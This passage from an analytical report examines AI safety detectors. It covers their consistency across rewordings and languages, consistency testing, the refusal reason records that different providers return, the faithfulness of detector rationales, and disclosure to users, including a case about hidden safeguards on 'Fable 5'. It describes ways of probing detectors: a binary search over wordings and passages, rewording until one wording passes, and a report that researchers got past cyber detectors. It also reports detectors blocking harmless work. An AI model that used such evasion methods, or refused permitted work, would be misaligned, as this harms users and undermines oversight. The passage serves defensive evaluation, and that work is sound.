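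Some of these flips were reasonable because the paired requests differed in meaning. One pair treated as equivalent was "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access", but the second sounds more like ordinary security advice. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs the checking model accepted as equivalent met the researchers' own threshold for similarity, although a stricter setting raised that share. The published flip rates therefore probably overstate how often like requests are treated differently.

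Pinneri and Louizos also retrained the detectors to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score. This cut the larger Llama Guard model's average flip rate from 45% to 25%. When they used the plain average of the paraphrases' scores as the target, the detectors became more consistent partly by labeling more replies safe, and their accuracy fell. A provider that rewards consistency without checking accuracy could get the same result.

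Paraphrases can also reveal that a detector has memorised its training examples. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a detector for harm that builds up over several turns. It scored 0.997 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. After the researchers paraphrased the sentence templates used to build the test, the detector scored 0.42 on one type of attack.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) designed the most careful test of translation, in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They tested 19 detectors that approve or block each action an AI agent proposes. For 1,220 recorded actions, they translated the user's instruction into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and kept everything else identical. As a placebo, they changed only the spacing of the English instruction, which showed how often a verdict changed for no meaningful reason.

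Among the nine smaller detectors, translation into French changed 1.5% of verdicts beyond the placebo rate, and translation into Amharic changed 4.4%. Rewording in English had less effect and moved no general-purpose detector by more than 1.4 percentage points. In translation, several mid-sized detectors blocked up to five percentage points more harmless actions and some of the smallest missed more attacks, which an English-only test would not have shown.

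The effects on single requests can be much larger than the averages. One detector blocked 12% of the actions that followed a request for a Paris hotel recommendation in English, but 92% when the request was in Turkish.

Gemini 3.8 Flash changed no verdicts in any language. It also gave the same 3,660 verdicts when the researchers removed the request, so it was consistent because its verdicts did not depend on the request. Judging without the request worked on this benchmark, where the rest of the record held enough information, but it would fail where only the request shows that an action is legitimate.

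English rewording looks far more disruptive in Pinneri and Louizos's results than in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's. Part of the gap comes from how flips were counted. Pinneri and Louizos recorded a flip if any paraphrase in a set changed the label, while Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared one rewording at a time. Pinneri and Louizos also tested detectors that judge a piece of text rather than an action with a long record behind it.

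### A test with 200 requests

A provider can measure consistency by testing five wordings of each of 200 harmless requests from subjects where its detector is active. The wordings should resemble what users write, so some should be terse, some misspelled and some in the English of a second-language speaker. Someone who knows the policy should confirm that all five count as the same request before the detector scores any of them. Otherwise, reviewers may be tempted to explain away a mixed result as a difference in meaning. The account, product and conversation history should stay the same throughout.

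Suppose the results are as follows.

| Outcome across the five wordings | Sets | Blocks per set | Total blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pass | 158 | 0 | 0 |
| Always blocked | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| Mixed | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| All sets | 200 | | 120 |

The detector blocks 120 of the 1,000 requests, or 12%. Thirty of the 200 sets are mixed, a mixed-outcome rate of 15%. Half of the wrongful blocks fall in those 30 sets and depend on wording alone. A test with only one wording from each set would also have given a block rate of about 12%, but it could not have distinguished this detector from one that blocks every wording in 24 sets and none in the others.

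The 12 sets that never pass are probably blocked because of the written rules, the threshold or a deliberate safety margin. The remedy for the mixed sets is training on more varied wordings. Rephrasing helps only in the mixed sets, where three of the other four wordings pass. If every blocked user tried another wording at random, 37.5% would get through on the second try, so a message advising everyone to rephrase would mislead most of them.

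The provider should run the same test on prohibited requests, but count a set of wordings as a miss if any of them passes, because an attacker can try many wordings and needs only one to work. If the detector blocks four of five wordings of a harmful request, the set is a miss, although its block rate is 80%.

Some detectors give different answers to the same text, so the tester should also send each wording several times and include a placebo, such as a change in spacing. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's study, one model, gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spacing changed and 12.4% when the researchers added typing errors. Without the placebo, they might have attributed the changed verdicts to the typing errors rather than to noise.

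The mixed-outcome rate rises with the number of wordings, because each one is another chance of a different result, so providers can compare the rate only between tests that use the same number of wordings. The share of wording pairs that disagree avoids this problem. Five wordings make ten pairs, and if two of the five wordings are blocked, six of the pairs disagree. In the example, that comes to 180 of 2,000 pairs, or 9%. *MrGuard* (2025) uses a related measure to compare two languages, the share of matched prompts that get the same label in both.

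With 200 sets, the true mixed-outcome rate could be between about 11% and 21%. The 1,000 requests in those sets do not narrow that range much, because different wordings of the same request tend to get the same outcome.

A second run should send the same requests through each real product, with typical files, memory and connected servers in place. It should also include a few greetings with no task attached. If server names caused Famulare's fallbacks, a test on the API alone would have missed them.

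### Testing an update before release

Before releasing a new detector, a provider should run it and the old one on the same sets of requests and compare the outcomes request by request, because totals can hide changes. If an update lowers the number of blocks from 120 to 100, it may have released 20 requests and blocked nothing new, or it may have released 60 and blocked 40 that the old detector allowed. In the second case, some users will find that they can no longer do work they could do before the update.

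An update meant to stop one attack needs to be tested on prompts similar to that attack. *PatchBench* (2026) offers a way to do this, though it tests changes to a model's internal activations rather than separate detectors. It generates 29 related prompts from each successful jailbreak. Ten are harmless. Five of these keep the structure of the original request but replace its purpose, and five use its alarming words in an innocent context. The other 19 prompts keep the harmful intent but change the wording.

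Anthropic's detector of 30 June, trained after the Amazon report, needs such a test. Anthropic's check against the reported technique covers the harmful requests. The harmless ones would include ordinary debugging requests laid out like the attack, and questions about what an exploit is. Before testing, the provider can set a limit on newly blocked harmless requests, and delay the release if the update exceeds it. Some of the test sets should stay hidden from the team that trains the detector, or the detector may only learn to pass the test.

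Customers need a smaller version of this test, because a detector can change while the model's name stays the same. Sending a fixed set of requests every week would reveal a change within days. Total benchmark scores are a poor substitute because they don't show how many tasks the detector passed to another model. AInauten reports that Fable 5 scored about ten points lower on one benchmark after its return in July than it had in June. The stricter detector may have passed more of the tasks to Opus 4.8.

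### Whether account signals are unfair

Anthropic says it considers "a range of account trust signals" to block fewer legitimate requests, so two people who send identical words from identical setups may get different outcomes. This is inconsistent if the policy covers only the text, but may not be if the policy also covers evidence about who sent it.

The case for using such evidence is strong when the text of a request doesn't show whether the user is a pharmacist or a poisoner. Suppose that one in 10,000 ordinary users who ask about chemistry means harm, but only one in a million users with a confirmed hospital employer does. If people who mean harm are 100 times as likely as others to ask a particular question, the chance that the person asking it means harm is about 1% for an ordinary user and 0.01% for a hospital employee. A provider that ignored the employer would have to block both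 users or allow both, and either choice would produce more errors than treating them differently.

But the ordinary pharmacist, who has no confirmed employer, still gets blocked despite being just as harmless as the hospital colleague. Signals such as account age, payment method or country would put the same burden on new users, poorer users and whole nationalities. Past blocks would be an especially bad signal. If each fallback after "hello!" had counted against Famulare's account, the detector's first mistake would have made later ones more likely.

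Using an account signal is easier to defend when it bears on the user's purpose and the user can learn about it and correct it, as with verified access. Using signals that mainly stand in for nationality or income, or that repeat the detector's earlier errors, treats users unequally even if it improves average accuracy. Providers can check for this by sending the same 200 harmless requests from accounts that differ in one signal at a time. If harmless users with one value of a signal are blocked much more often, the provider should have to show how much harm using that signal prevents.

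## Passing the reason from the detector to the application

When a detector blocks the pharmacist's question, the application has little information about why beyond the structured data returned with the block, called the reason record. This record may include a category, a score, some matched text or a written explanation, but sometimes it includes only the fact that something stopped the request. Any true explanation the pharmacist later receives therefore has to be based on this record.

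### What a detector can report

Most detectors report a category, which names the policy area but not the cause of the decision. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the Gemini models on Google Cloud, gives an example. A developer instructs Gemini to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. In the sample output, the filter blocks the reply as harassment, which Google defines as abusive comments "targeting another individual", although nobody was being harassed. The category correctly identifies the filter that blocked the reply, but it doesn't show which words triggered it.

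Categories also depend on each provider's list. The question about the painkiller would probably count as biology on Claude, self-harm on Microsoft's service and dangerous content on Google's.

A probability score estimates how likely content is to be harmful, and a severity score estimates how bad the harm would be. Google's *Safety settings* compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, although the second describes worse violence. The Gemini API blocks on probability alone. On Google Cloud, the default method blocks content that reaches the threshold on either measure. The stubbed-toe reply scored 0.72 for probability and 0.31 for severity, so the word "harassment" alone makes the reply sound worse than the full record does.

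A developer needs to know the threshold to interpret a score. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a content filter set to high strength blocks content even when its confidence is low. The record lists both the confidence and the strength, so a developer can tell such a borderline block from a clear one, which the category "violence" alone would not show. AWS and Microsoft can also return these records without blocking anything, so a developer can collect them from real traffic before choosing a setting.

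Some filters return more specific information, such as the text they matched. AWS can return the name of the forbidden topic or the exact email address that a privacy filter found. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations*, the filter for copied code returns the address and licence of a public repository containing the code. Another Microsoft filter checks for claims that the source documents don't support, and can return the start and end positions of the passage. In Microsoft's samples, however, those positions appear only when the filter lets the text through, and the results for blocked text show only that the filter found something.

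Mostly, only detectors that look for particular names, patterns or passages can return the matched text. A detector that scores a whole request, as the pharmacist's does, may have no single phrase to return. A detector built on a language model can write a rationale, such as "the user asks for a toxic dose and gives no clinical reason". If accurate, that rationale would be the most helpful record for the pharmacist.

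### Claude's refusal record

Anthropic returns a detector refusal on Claude as a normal response whose stop reason, the field that records why the output ended, is "refusal". A details field then gives a category and a short explanation. There are five categories:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| cyber | Possible cyber harm, such as malware or exploit development |
| bio | Possible biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods |
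| frontier_llm | Possible help with developing competing AI models |
| reasoning_extraction | Asking the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its reply |
| general_harms | Areas of the usage policy outside the other four |

Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger refusals in the "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" and "general_harms" categories, so a "bio" refusal doesn't show that the pharmacist asked for anything dangerous. Some refusals also have reasons other than danger. Anthropic restricts help with competing models under its commercial terms, so an application that told every blocked user that their request was unsafe would mislead some of them.

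The "reasoning_extraction" category comes closest to identifying a cause. Anthropic lists the usual triggers, such as a scratchpad that the model must fill in before answering, or a "reasoning" field in structured output. The triggering wording may be in the developer's own instructions or tool descriptions. A developer who receives this category knows what to look for, but the developer of the pharmacist's application can't tell from "bio" what to change.

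The explanation is written for people to read, and Anthropic advises developers to display it but not to write code that depends on its wording. In Anthropic's own sample, the explanation for a "cyber" refusal is that the request "could enable cyber harm". For the same category, the sample in AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* is that the request "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content". The first wording leaves open that the request was harmless, while the second reads like a finding that the user broke the rules. Neither includes any detail about the request, so the explanation seems to add little to the category except a tone that the developer doesn't control.

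Both fields can also be null (empty) when the refusal fits no named category. Anthropic describes this as a normal and permanent value, so an application shouldn't wait for a reason or substitute the most common category. A null also differs from "general_harms", which at least places the request under the usage policy.

In 2025, Anthropic returned only the stop reason and told developers to write their own message. This mattered less when a model had detectors for only one subject. Anthropic could explain all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's blocks in one help article because its filters covered only weapons of mass destruction. With five categories, the stop reason alone no longer shows even which subject triggered the refusal.

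Developers also had to update their applications to recognise the new stop reason. The code editor Zed (2025) added support for it in a release on 23 May. Anthropic's 2025 documentation included a fixed string that triggers a refusal, which let developers test how their software handled refusals without writing a dangerous prompt.

### What other products return

The table compares Claude with other widely used services and detectors. Llama Guard is Meta's family of open-weight detectors, and NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's guardrail software.

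| Product | What the developer receives | What the user sees by default | Who writes that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | A normal response marked "refusal", with a category and explanation that can be null | Nothing, or the part of the reply already shown | The developer, who can also display Anthropic's explanation |
| Azure OpenAI | An error for a blocked prompt, or a normal response marked "content_filter" for a blocked reply; annotations can add categories and severity | Whatever the application does with the error or missing text | The developer, or Microsoft if the application prints the error |
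| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | A response marked "guardrail_intervened"; the reason comes only with tracing switched on | A prepared message in place of the reply | The developer, in advance |
| Gemini API | An error with a code such as "safety" or "jailbreak", and a message | Whatever the application does with the error | The developer, or Google if the application prints the error |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | A block reason for a prompt; for a reply, a finish reason and scores for each category | No reply text | The developer |
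| NeMo Guardrails, self-check | A yes-or-no decision | "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." | NVIDIA, unless the developer changes it |
| Llama Guard | "Safe", or "unsafe" with category codes | Nothing | The developer |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | A label in the developer's chosen format, with the model's reasoning | Nothing | The developer |

In most of these products, the application developer writes the message, even where another company trained the detector and wrote its rules. On AWS, the developer must also write it before anyone makes a request. *CreateGuardrail* requires one message for blocked prompts and another for blocked replies, each up to 500 characters, and these two messages have to cover every policy in the guardrail.

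The example guardrail in AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* blocks one topic and returns the message "Sorry, I can't answer questions about heavy metal music." If the developer later added a violence filter without changing the message, a user who triggered that filter would get the same sentence about music. The developer can avoid this by writing a vaguer message, or by switching on tracing and choosing the message after each block.

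Error messages from the provider can also mislead about whether the input or the reply was blocked. In the Gemini API, the code "safety" covers both cases, but Google's sample message ends with "Please modify your input and retry." If the reply set off the filter, there may be nothing wrong with the input. Microsoft's sample error for a blocked prompt reads "The response was filtered", although the model had not responded. Another field in the same error correctly identifies the prompt, but an application that prints only the message passes on the mistake.

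Google's current Gemini API format gives less detail than its older one, which had separate fields for blocked prompts and blocked replies and included safety ratings, much as Google Cloud still does. However, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so a developer who receives a block from one has usually turned it on and can at least look up the setting. Google's built-in protections, such as those for child safety, always apply.

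Google Cloud's codes also include "other", which covers any reason that lacks its own code. Google mentions unsupported languages alongside this code, so an "other" block might have nothing to do with harm.

A yes-or-no detector gives the developer even less information. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* describes a self-check in which a language model answers "yes" if the input should be blocked, but the function around it returns "True" if the input should be allowed. A developer who confuses the two values would log every block as a pass. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a more informative NeMo query, which returns the status of each check and the name of the one that blocked the text, such as "detect sensitive data on input".

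### Whether a written rationale is the real reason

An ordinary classifier cannot cite the rule a request broke. As OpenAI explains, such a classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. If a refusal it triggers mentions a rule, a person or another program added that explanation.

The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy as input and generate reasoning before giving a label. OpenAI offers this reasoning to help developers understand how the model reaches its decisions. The reasoning would help with this only if it were faithful, meaning that it described what actually produced the label.

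OpenAI's published comparisons measure whether models choose the right labels, not how well they explain them. In its internal test, a model had to match the correct labels for several policies at once, and it would still have received full marks if it had reached them through bad reasoning. OpenAI began training Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind these models, by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. This encourages reasoning that leads to the right label, but that reasoning may not be a complete account of what influenced the model.

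There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether detectors' rationales faithfully describe what caused their verdicts. The translation study by Demirkiran and Ernstberger offers some indirect evidence, although it tested verdicts, not explanations. Changing the spacing altered gpt-oss-120b's verdicts, and no rationale about the instruction's meaning could have explained that difference. OpenAI made its larger safeguard model from gpt-oss-120b, though the extra training may have made that model's verdicts more consistent. Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts did not depend on the user's request, so any rationale that cited the request as the reason would have been wrong about the cause.

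The order of the fields in the answer matters too. A sample prompt from Groq, a company that hosts open models for developers, has gpt-oss-safeguard return a violation flag, then a category, then a one-line rationale. The model writes the rationale after giving its verdict, so the rationale is at best a summary of the longer reasoning that came before the answer. Putting the rationale first would remove this problem but would not make the rationale faithful.

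A provider can test a rationale by changing the part of the request that it cites. Suppose the detector blocks the pharmacist's question and gives the rationale that it lacks clinical context. The provider adds "I am checking a prescription on a hospital ward" and sends the question again. If the detector still blocks it, the missing context was either not the reason for the block or not the only one. If the question passes, the result supports the rationale, though the added words might have helped for some other reason.

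The tester therefore also needs a comparison that changes a feature the rationale does not cite, such as the name of the hospital. Suppose that across 200 blocked requests, changing the cited feature removes 60% of the blocks and changing an uncited one removes 10%. The rationales then contain information about the decisions. If the figures were 30% and 28%, the rationales would contain almost none, however sensible they sounded. The tester should run each version several times, as in a consistency test.

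Until a detector has passed a test like this, its rationale is more useful to a reviewer, who can treat it as a lead and check it against the policy, than to the pharmacist. OpenAI says that the safeguard models' reasoning is not meant for end users. An application that quotes a rationale can accurately attribute it to the detector, but cannot accurately present it as the cause of the block.

### Where the reason goes missing

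Because Claude returns a detector refusal as a successful response, a dashboard of error rates can stay flat while users get no answers. Anthropic also marks a refused item in a batch of requests as "succeeded", and only its stop reason shows that the detector blocked it. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn can carry the stop reason of a normal one, and its details can be null, so developers have to check two fields and treat the turn as refused if either contains "refusal". Anthropic advises developers to log every refusal as a separate event, along with every request that a fallback model then answered, and to raise an alert when the gap between the two counts grows.

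When a service returns a block as an error, monitoring software may count it as a technical fault, and the application may show the pharmacist a message saying that something went wrong and to try again later. The application may also resend the blocked request automatically. A developer can prevent this by checking the error code before applying the usual rules for failed requests.

An empty reply doesn't prove a block either. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, Claude sometimes ends its turn without returning any text, usually after receiving a tool result, and the stop reason is then "end_turn". An application that treats every empty reply as a refusal will wrongly tell some users that a detector blocked them. If it instead assumes that the turn is finished, it will follow a real block with a prompt such as "Please continue" and probably get another refusal. Google explains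 that when Google Cloud blocks a prompt, the response omits the field that normally holds the reply. Code that expects that field may crash before anyone reads the reason.

On Amazon's platform, the stop reason is "guardrail_intervened" even when a privacy filter only replaces a name with a placeholder and lets the rest of the reply through. An application that discards every response with that stop reason loses usable answers and counts them as refusals. Only the trace shows whether the reply was masked or blocked, and because the trace contains the original name, AWS warns developers not to log it with ordinary responses.

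Software between the detector and the user can lose part of the record. In the bug report *Python*, orsharab (2023) complained that Microsoft's Semantic Kernel library dropped the part of the error that gave the reason for the block. Infor, a business software company, passes on more. The sample response in its *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints* gives the category and shows whether the input or the output triggered Amazon's filter, but it omits the filter's confidence and strength. Its fixed text, "Blocked due to policy violation," states a violation as fact, although a filter set to high strength could have acted on a low-confidence detection.

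When the record contains no category, people tend to guess one. In *Content filters hitting with no explanation despite being set to annotate only*, LaBossiere (2026) describes asking GPT-5.2 on Microsoft's platform what a particular company does. The reply was a stock apology that looked like a model refusal. The record gave "content_filter" as the reason, but the field for the filter's findings was null. A volunteer moderator suggested that a built-in filter layer had blocked the question without reporting why, and also suggested checking whether LaBossiere's settings applied to that deployment. Either explanation could be right, but the record doesn't show which.

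In a health case from the following month, two people guessed at different reasons for a block. *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction* (Rota, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about vaccines from public-health sources. It could answer "Do they contain poisons?", but the filter blocked "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" Rota quoted only the error code and status. A Microsoft moderator suggested ambiguous wording, sensitive phrases in the source data or an overcautious filter. A volunteer replied that the filter was treating the question as medical misinformation.

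The volunteer's explanation is more specific, but it is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's documentation, which does not list medical misinformation as a filter category. The volunteer also advised Rota to save the full filter results, which was more useful than either guess because the results might have shown which category triggered the filter. Without them, Rota could easily have rewritten the assistant's prompts to fix a problem the assistant did not have.

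### The record for the pharmacist's question

Suppose the pharmacist asks Claude at what dose the painkiller damages the liver, and a detector blocks the request. The relevant part of the response might look like this, with an invented explanation modelled on Anthropic's sample for "cyber":

```json
{
  "content": [],
  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": {
    "type": "refusal",
    "category": "bio",
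    "explanation": "This request was declined because it could enable biological harm."
  },
  "usage": { "input_tokens": 41, "output_tokens": 0 }
}
```

The most specific statement this supports is, "An automated check stopped this request before the model answered. It flagged the request for possible biological harm, a category that legitimate life-science work can also trigger." The empty content and zero output tokens support the first sentence, and the category and Anthropic's published description of it support the second.

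The statement refers to the request rather than the question because the record does not identify which text triggered the detector. If the application also sent a file or earlier messages, one of those may have triggered it. For the same reason, the application cannot truthfully report that the word "dose" triggered the detector, that the pharmacist broke a rule, or that the model chose not to answer.

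Other records would support different statements about the same question:

| What the record contains | Most specific true statement |
|---|---|
| A Claude refusal with a null category | An automated check stopped this request and gave no category. |
| An Azure annotation of "self-harm, medium", marked as filtered | An automated filter classed this request as self-harm content of medium severity and blocked it. |
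| An Amazon trace naming the denied topic "toxic doses" | This request matched a topic that the operator of this service has excluded: toxic doses. |
| A Gemini error with the code "safety" | A safety filter blocked either the request or the reply. |
| A NeMo self-check result of "yes" | An automated check decided that the service should not answer this request. |

The Amazon record allows the most useful statement to the user because the developer defined the topic and knows what it was meant to exclude. The pharmacist could take that statement to the hospital's software team and ask them to change the topic's definition.

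An application that uses several of these products should convert their responses into one format. Each entry should record the time, the request's identifier, the product and model, whether a detector, the model or input validation stopped the request, and whether the block came before or during the reply. It should keep the category, scores and explanation exactly as they arrived, including any nulls. If someone later adds a suspected cause, it should go in a separate field with that person's name, so that nobody mistakes it for the detector's output. Another field should record whether the detector ran, because Microsoft's service can return an unfiltered answer when its filter is down.

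## Deciding what to disclose

Even when the reason record is complete, the provider and the application developer must decide how much of it the user should see. The provider makes part of that decision when it designs the record, and the developer makes the rest when writing the message. Both are free to choose unless a law requires them to give reasons.

### Four levels of detail

They can hide the intervention, report only that a check blocked the request, name the policy area, or name the rule and the passage that triggered the detector. The table applies these options to the question about the painkiller.

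| What the provider discloses | What the pharmacist learns | What a poisoner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The pharmacist gets a weakened answer and takes it for the model's best | Nothing directly |
| That a check blocked the request | The answer is missing on purpose | This wording fails |
| The policy area | The check suspected biological harm, so it may have misread a clinical question | Little more, since the poisoner knows what the question was about |
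| The rule and the passage | Questions about toxic doses need a clinical context, and this one gave none | Which words to change and which excuse to add |

Any visible block gives an attacker some information. Suppose a poisoner writes 1,000 versions of the question, ordered from innocent to explicit, and the detector blocks every version past a certain point. Testing the middle version shows which half contains that point. Repeating this on the remaining half finds the point within ten tests, because 2^10 is 1,024. Naming the policy area hardly speeds up this search.

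Naming the passage that triggered a refusal doesn't help an attacker much. If one sentence in a 20-sentence prompt triggers the detector, the attacker can find it in about five tests by repeatedly removing half of the remaining sentences. Naming the rule can help more, because it may suggest a pretext such as "I work on a hospital ward". But these details also help harmless users. A programmer whose git hashes triggered a weapons detector could have fixed the problem at once if the message had pointed to the hashes.

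A provider can also disclose that a safeguard exists without telling users when it acts on their requests. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard of this kind.

### The hidden safeguards on Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, chat users saw a notice whenever the model's detectors for cybersecurity, biology and distillation passed a request to Opus 4.8. They saw no notice when another set of safeguards, aimed at people building the most advanced language models, took effect. Anthropic described these safeguards on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, a document of test results and safety disclosures. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) quotes the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

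The safeguards covered requests such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train a model across many machines. Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, shifting the model's internal activations with "steering vectors", and adjusting a small part of the model through extra training. It expected "minimal behavioral impact" on other work, according to a passage thezvi quoted. Early prototypes had been less precise. In the revised system card, Anthropic reports that they caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, and that the launched version did not increase that distress.

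Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, the safeguards would have weakened responses to about 30% or more of their requests.

Anthropic's terms already banned the use of Claude to develop competing models. In the system card, the company worried that other developers would build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic later added a national security reason, which was that Claude should not help adversaries of the United States optimise their chips.

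Developers and researchers objected within hours. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel site and had trained a ranking model for it, pointed out that ordinary companies now do work once confined to AI laboratories. If Claude gave bad advice on that work, Ready could not tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had taken effect. According to Futurism, the research firm SemiAnalysis complained that filters were already catching its work on running models on graphics chips. Nobody outside Anthropic could check whether the hidden safeguards had weakened any of Claude's answers.

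Some critics accepted that Anthropic could restrict this work and mainly objected to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, called the visible filters frustrating but consistent and asked why AI research didn't get a visible filter too. A Reddit user quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* thought an open refusal was fair, but described the hidden version as taking customers' money and "poisoning your code base".

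Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anybody else who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the episode strengthened the argument that AI safety is a cover for monopoly (both quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect felt Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*.

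Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after the launch. It told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and apologised. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. The restriction on frontier model development stayed. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop that restriction too. Lambert credited Anthropic with acting quickly but thought it had not fully restored trust.

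### Anthropic's case for hiding them

Anthropic explained why it originally chose invisible safeguards in a statement that Willison reproduces. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", it wrote, and making them robust takes time. It said that "Invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly", which had allowed it to launch quickly with very few false positives.

A visible block does make probing easier, because the attacker learns from one test whether a wording is blocked. With a hidden safeguard, the attacker has to judge the quality of the replies. Suppose the full model solves 80% of a set of coding tasks and the weakened model solves 60%. The attacker would need about 80 tasks with each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the standard calculation for comparing two proportions.

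But a company training a rival model can run and grade hundreds of coding tasks automatically, which Ready cannot do every time an answer looks odd. The secrecy therefore offered the least protection against well-funded competitors, who also knew from the system card to test for it.

Providers can make probing more expensive without hiding the block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users pay for requests that the biology, distillation and frontier-model detectors block before any output. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, but it is small for short prompts. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 1,000 probes of 1,000 tokens each would cost $10. Harmless users also pay when a detector blocks them by mistake. Suspending accounts that send long runs of near-identical requests would probably deter attackers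 more.

Visible safeguards can also be robust. Anthropic tested Fable 5's cybersecurity detectors before launch and concluded that breaking them was extremely difficult, though not impossible. Amazon's researchers got past them within days, but reached only the safety margin.

Anthropic's claim that hidden safeguards can be narrower is harder to test. It expected the hidden ones to affect 0.03% of traffic, while its visible detectors triggered in just under 5% of sessions. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures traffic and the other sessions, and because far more people ask about biology than about chip design. A fair test would compare how often the frontier-model safeguard triggered before and after it became visible, but Anthropic's help page doesn't give those rates.

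Anthropic's later updates suggest that visible safeguards can be narrowed over time. By September, Anthropic listed frontier model development among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates and called the set of restricted tasks narrow. The biology detector was visible throughout, and Anthropic still narrowed it sharply in August. That took two months, which supports the claim that visible safeguards take time to get right. In the meantime, Anthropic could have used a broad visible detector for AI research, as it did for biology. This would have blocked more harmless work, but the people affected would have known they were being blocked.

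When Anthropic apologized, it warned that "users may experience more false positives". The later increase in false positives during coding and debugging came from the response to the Amazon report rather than from greater openness. Anthropic's published figures don't show whether AI researchers were wrongly blocked more often once the safeguard became visible.

The promise of very few false positives also rested on Anthropic's own count. When a safeguard wrongly weakens an answer in secret, the user can't report the mistake as they could a visible block, so the provider loses evidence it needs to correct the safeguard.

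### Visible fallbacks and benchmark scores

Visible fallbacks also let outsiders estimate how safeguards affect a model's performance. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives Fable 5's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those the detectors sent to it, and the combined score was 22.0%. These figures imply that about 15% of the tasks went to Opus 4.8. If the safeguards had been hidden, testers would have seen only the combined score and could not have separated the model's ability from the effect of the detectors.

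The same article argues that Fable 5's safeguards, though visible, made it impossible to measure the model's abilities directly. Counting refusals as failures cut its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%. With disclosure, a tester knows which answers are missing but not what the model would have answered.

People can also miss a notice. When Fable 5 returned in July, many users were convinced that it had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that its weights had not changed, and that an outside benchmarking firm needed a day to show that a detector was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Someone who reads only an agent's finished work, or the average score on a benchmark, may never see a notice shown during the session. Developers should therefore record the fallback with the result as well as show it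 on screen.

### ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations

OpenAI faced a similar dispute over ChatGPT in September 2025. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September, it announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. It would do this whichever model the user had selected.

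Later that month, subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that many liked for its warmth, noticed that another model was answering some of their messages. ChatGPT did not announce the switch in the conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said on the social network X that OpenAI was testing the system, that it worked message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

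Users objected that they were paying for one model and receiving another, that they could not turn the routing off, and that ordinary emotional messages triggered it. In early October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, to respond better to distress, and began routing these conversations to it. ChatGPT still named the model only when a user asked.

This is weaker than the notice Anthropic adopted, because users will only ask about a switch if they already suspect one. OpenAI had a better motive for its routing than Anthropic had for weakening answers, since it believed the second model would serve these users better. Many users still objected, partly because they had lost a choice without being told at the time. A notice that mentioned signs of distress could upset someone in a crisis or insult someone who was merely sad. A small label with the model's name would have disclosed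 the switch without making a judgement about the user.

### Removal explanations on Reddit

More evidence on disclosure comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators and their bots remove about a fifth of posts. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied a sample of 32 million posts and used regression models to relate explanations for removals to what users did afterwards. Users who received explanations had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

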